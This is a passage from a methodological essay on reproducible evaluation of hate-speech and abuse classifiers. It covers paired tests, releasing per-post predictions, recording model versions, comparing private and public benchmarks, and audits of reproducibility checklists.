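Repeated training runs show how much a classifier's score varies by chance in training, but not how much it depends on the choice of test posts. To account for that, the team needs a paired test. A paired bootstrap can cover both if each repetition randomly draws one run of each classifier as well as a new sample of test posts.

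### Step 7: Release a prediction for every test post

The team publishes a file that lists each post's number, the classifier's score and its decision. Other researchers can then apply McNemar's test without running the classifier. Hu's release already allows this. They can also use the scores to try other thresholds or compare results on posts with and without slurs.

Such a file also helps when the test set has to change. If someone asks for their post to be removed, the creators can publish a new version of the set without it. Anyone with an earlier team's prediction file can then update that team's score by deleting the post's line and recalculating, even if the classifier no longer exists.

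Owners of hidden test sets have a reason to withhold item-by-item results, because a developer who could see which answers were wrong could work out the labels. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, releases only overall scores for its private part.

### Step 8: Record the model version and date

A checksum of the model file identifies the version of a publicly downloadable model. For an online service, the team should record the model's name, any version number and the date of each request, because the owner can change the model without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. The same record should include the prompt and the written policy.

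Small technical settings may also affect whether scores are comparable. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of his main ranking because he had run it at different numerical precisions on different test sets.

The evaluation code also needs a version number. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of how researchers test language-processing systems, notes that software bugs can persist even when other researchers reproduce a result. A second team that runs the same faulty code will get the same wrong score.

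### Step 9: Link private results to public ones

A team that cannot publish its main dataset can still run a public baseline on it, and run its own classifier on a public test set. Suppose classifier A scores 0.90 on its owner's private set, and a public baseline, C, scores 0.88 on the same set. Another team's classifier, B, scores 0.82 on a public set, and C scores 0.70 on that set.

| Classifier | Private set | Public set |
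|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | not tested |
| B | not tested | 0.82 |
| C, the public baseline | 0.88 | 0.70 |

If both leads pass a paired test, A is better than C by 0.02 on the private set, and B is better than C by 0.12 on the public set. The private set also seems easier, at least for C.

B's gain is six times as large as A's, but B is not necessarily better. C scored only 0.12 below perfect on the private set, so A would have needed a perfect score to match B's gain.

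Measuring each gain as a share of the room for improvement doesn't solve the problem, because the share depends on what counts as the maximum score. If the maximum is 1.00, A closed 17% of the gap (0.02 of 0.12) and B closed 40% (0.12 of 0.30). But no classifier can be expected to reach 1.00 on labels that people disagree about. If a careful human would score 0.91 on the private set and 0.90 on the public one, and those scores are used as the maximums, A closed 67% of the gap (0.02 of 0.03) and B closed 60% (0.12 of 0.20), which reverses the order. Nobody outside the company can check the 0.91.

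Running A on the public set would show which classifier is better on those posts, subject to a paired test. A would be ahead of B if it scored 0.86 and behind if it scored 0.76. A low score might only mean that A's owner trained it on a different definition of abuse, so the owner should publish the label mapping and choose a threshold on the public validation data.

The result would still not show which classifier is better on the private set. To find out, A's owner would have to run B on it, which is possible if B's developers release their model. GUIGuard-Bench offers something similar to outside developers. It runs a fixed procedure on its private examples through the developer's own interface, and it calls for the private and public scores to be reported separately.

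Both teams must also use the same copy of the baseline, C. When Yahoo's researchers built their own version of an earlier method, it scored 0.05 higher than the original. If each team trained its own copy of C, a difference of that size could easily exceed A's lead.

### What checklists, data statements and model cards ask for

Conferences on language processing already ask authors about some of these practices. In the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, introduced in 2020, authors state whether their paper reports, for example, the number of training runs, the data split and a link to the data. Later conferences replaced it with the Responsible NLP Checklist, which also covers ethics and the treatment of annotators.

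The later checklist asks whether a score is an average, a maximum or a single run, and how the data was split. It asks about the licence but does not directly ask whether other researchers can obtain the data. It does not mention duplicates, authors who appear in both training and test sets, thresholds or individual predictions. Mu and colleagues propose adding a question about duplicates.

These forms do not rule out private data. The completed checklist in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which used public data, has an item for describing any non-public dataset in detail and justifying its use. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on openness, counts an evaluation as reproducible if the data are public or if outsiders could build a "reasonable facsimile" from the description. A developer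 can also earn the point by explaining why reproduction is impossible. With a facsimile, others could replicate a finding but could not run a paired test or rank their own classifier against the published score.

Two other kinds of document describe the data and the model. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018. These record who wrote the texts, who labelled them and how the creators chose them, which helps readers judge whether two test sets contain similar material. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and one of their two examples was a card for Perspective's toxicity classifier. A good card covers the eighth step and much of the fourth, because it gives the model's version, date, thresholds and results for different groups of people. But even with excellent cards, readers cannot rank two classifiers by scores from tests on different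 posts.

### How far papers follow them

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They could compare ten checklist items with a sample of 50 papers from 2018, and authors reported eight of these more often after the checklist was introduced. However, the later figures are self-reported. At a machine learning conference in 2019, 38.8% of authors said their code was available, but reviewers confirmed this for only 27.7%.

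Even by their authors' account, 28.9% of the submissions with new data included no download link, and 14.1% did not describe how the data was collected. Some authors may have planned to release the data once the conference accepted their paper.

The newer checklist has problems of its own. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the published checklists of 3,214 papers from a 2025 conference. Authors who answer "no" to a question must explain why, but 44.9% of the explanations in the conference's main track were missing or very short. Length is a rough measure, and Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a ten-word explanation can be perfectly adequate. The contradictions are stronger evidence of carelessness. In 15.5% of the main-track checklists, the authors answered "no" to a general question, such as whether they had used any datasets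 or code, and "yes" to a question that depended on it. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as 6%.)

Those two audits cover language processing in general. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (Wong, 2024) rates 48 hate speech detection systems published between 2016 and 2020. Only a third came with a discussion of possible biases, limitations or data quality, and only one gave detailed profiles of its annotators. Wong gave 81% of the systems full marks for reliability, but based that rating largely on the available documentation and did not re-run anything. Similarly, more than half of Wang and colleagues' 135 datasets do not report annotators' demographics, such as age and gender.

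None of these audits counted how many papers split their data by author, how many published a full table of counts or how many released individual predictions. It is therefore unclear how common most of the nine steps are in research on abusive language.

Filling in a checklist also doesn't guarantee that a result can be reproduced. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a study of reproducibility in computational social science, points out that researchers have mostly judged checklists by whether they improve reporting, and rarely by whether other teams then reproduce the work. Case studies often find that results are hard to reproduce even with the code and data.

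### Costs and objections

These practices take considerable labour. Rahman and colleagues spent about $5,000 building a dataset whose final version contains about 700 hateful tweets, or around $7 per hateful tweet, not counting the researchers' own time. They also warn that long exposure to such material may harm annotators' health. Training two classifiers five times on each of four datasets takes 40 runs, which is easy for a small classifier but expensive for a large language model.

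Authors may get little reward for building test sets. Magnusson and colleagues found that conferences accepted submissions with new data 5.1 percentage points less often than others. The difference may be due to the papers themselves rather than reviewers' preferences.

Privacy can conflict with several of these steps. Splitting by author, for example, requires a record of who wrote each post, and pseudonyms protect the writers only if the text can't be traced to them. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), a survey of publishing practices, notes that researchers can compare systems without seeing confidential data, for example when developers send their software to a host.

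Developers may also train on published test items. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models' grammar and translation, keeps its live items private for this reason and publishes only the method, the results and some examples. It acknowledges that outsiders therefore cannot reproduce a particular score. Keeping items private does not fully protect them, because testing a commercial model means sending it the questions, and some companies do not rule out training on them. Evaluators could use a public set for comparison and a private one to detect memorised answers, but they would have to build both.

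Wang and colleagues would object that each dataset has its own purpose, and that a classifier built for one community's rules may score poorly under another's. The nine steps let teams define abuse differently, but require each team to state its definition and to report results on its own data alongside results on public sets.

Smaller groups will find the fifth and sixth steps hardest, especially in languages that have only one dataset. Magnusson and colleagues caution that overly strict rules could stifle less represented research communities, and prefer checklists that let authors decide what applies. A group that cannot do everything should start by recording the counts, the individual predictions and the model version. This takes a few hours, and nobody can reconstruct them once the classifier or service is gone. Testing on more datasets can wait, because another team can do that later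 if the classifier is published.
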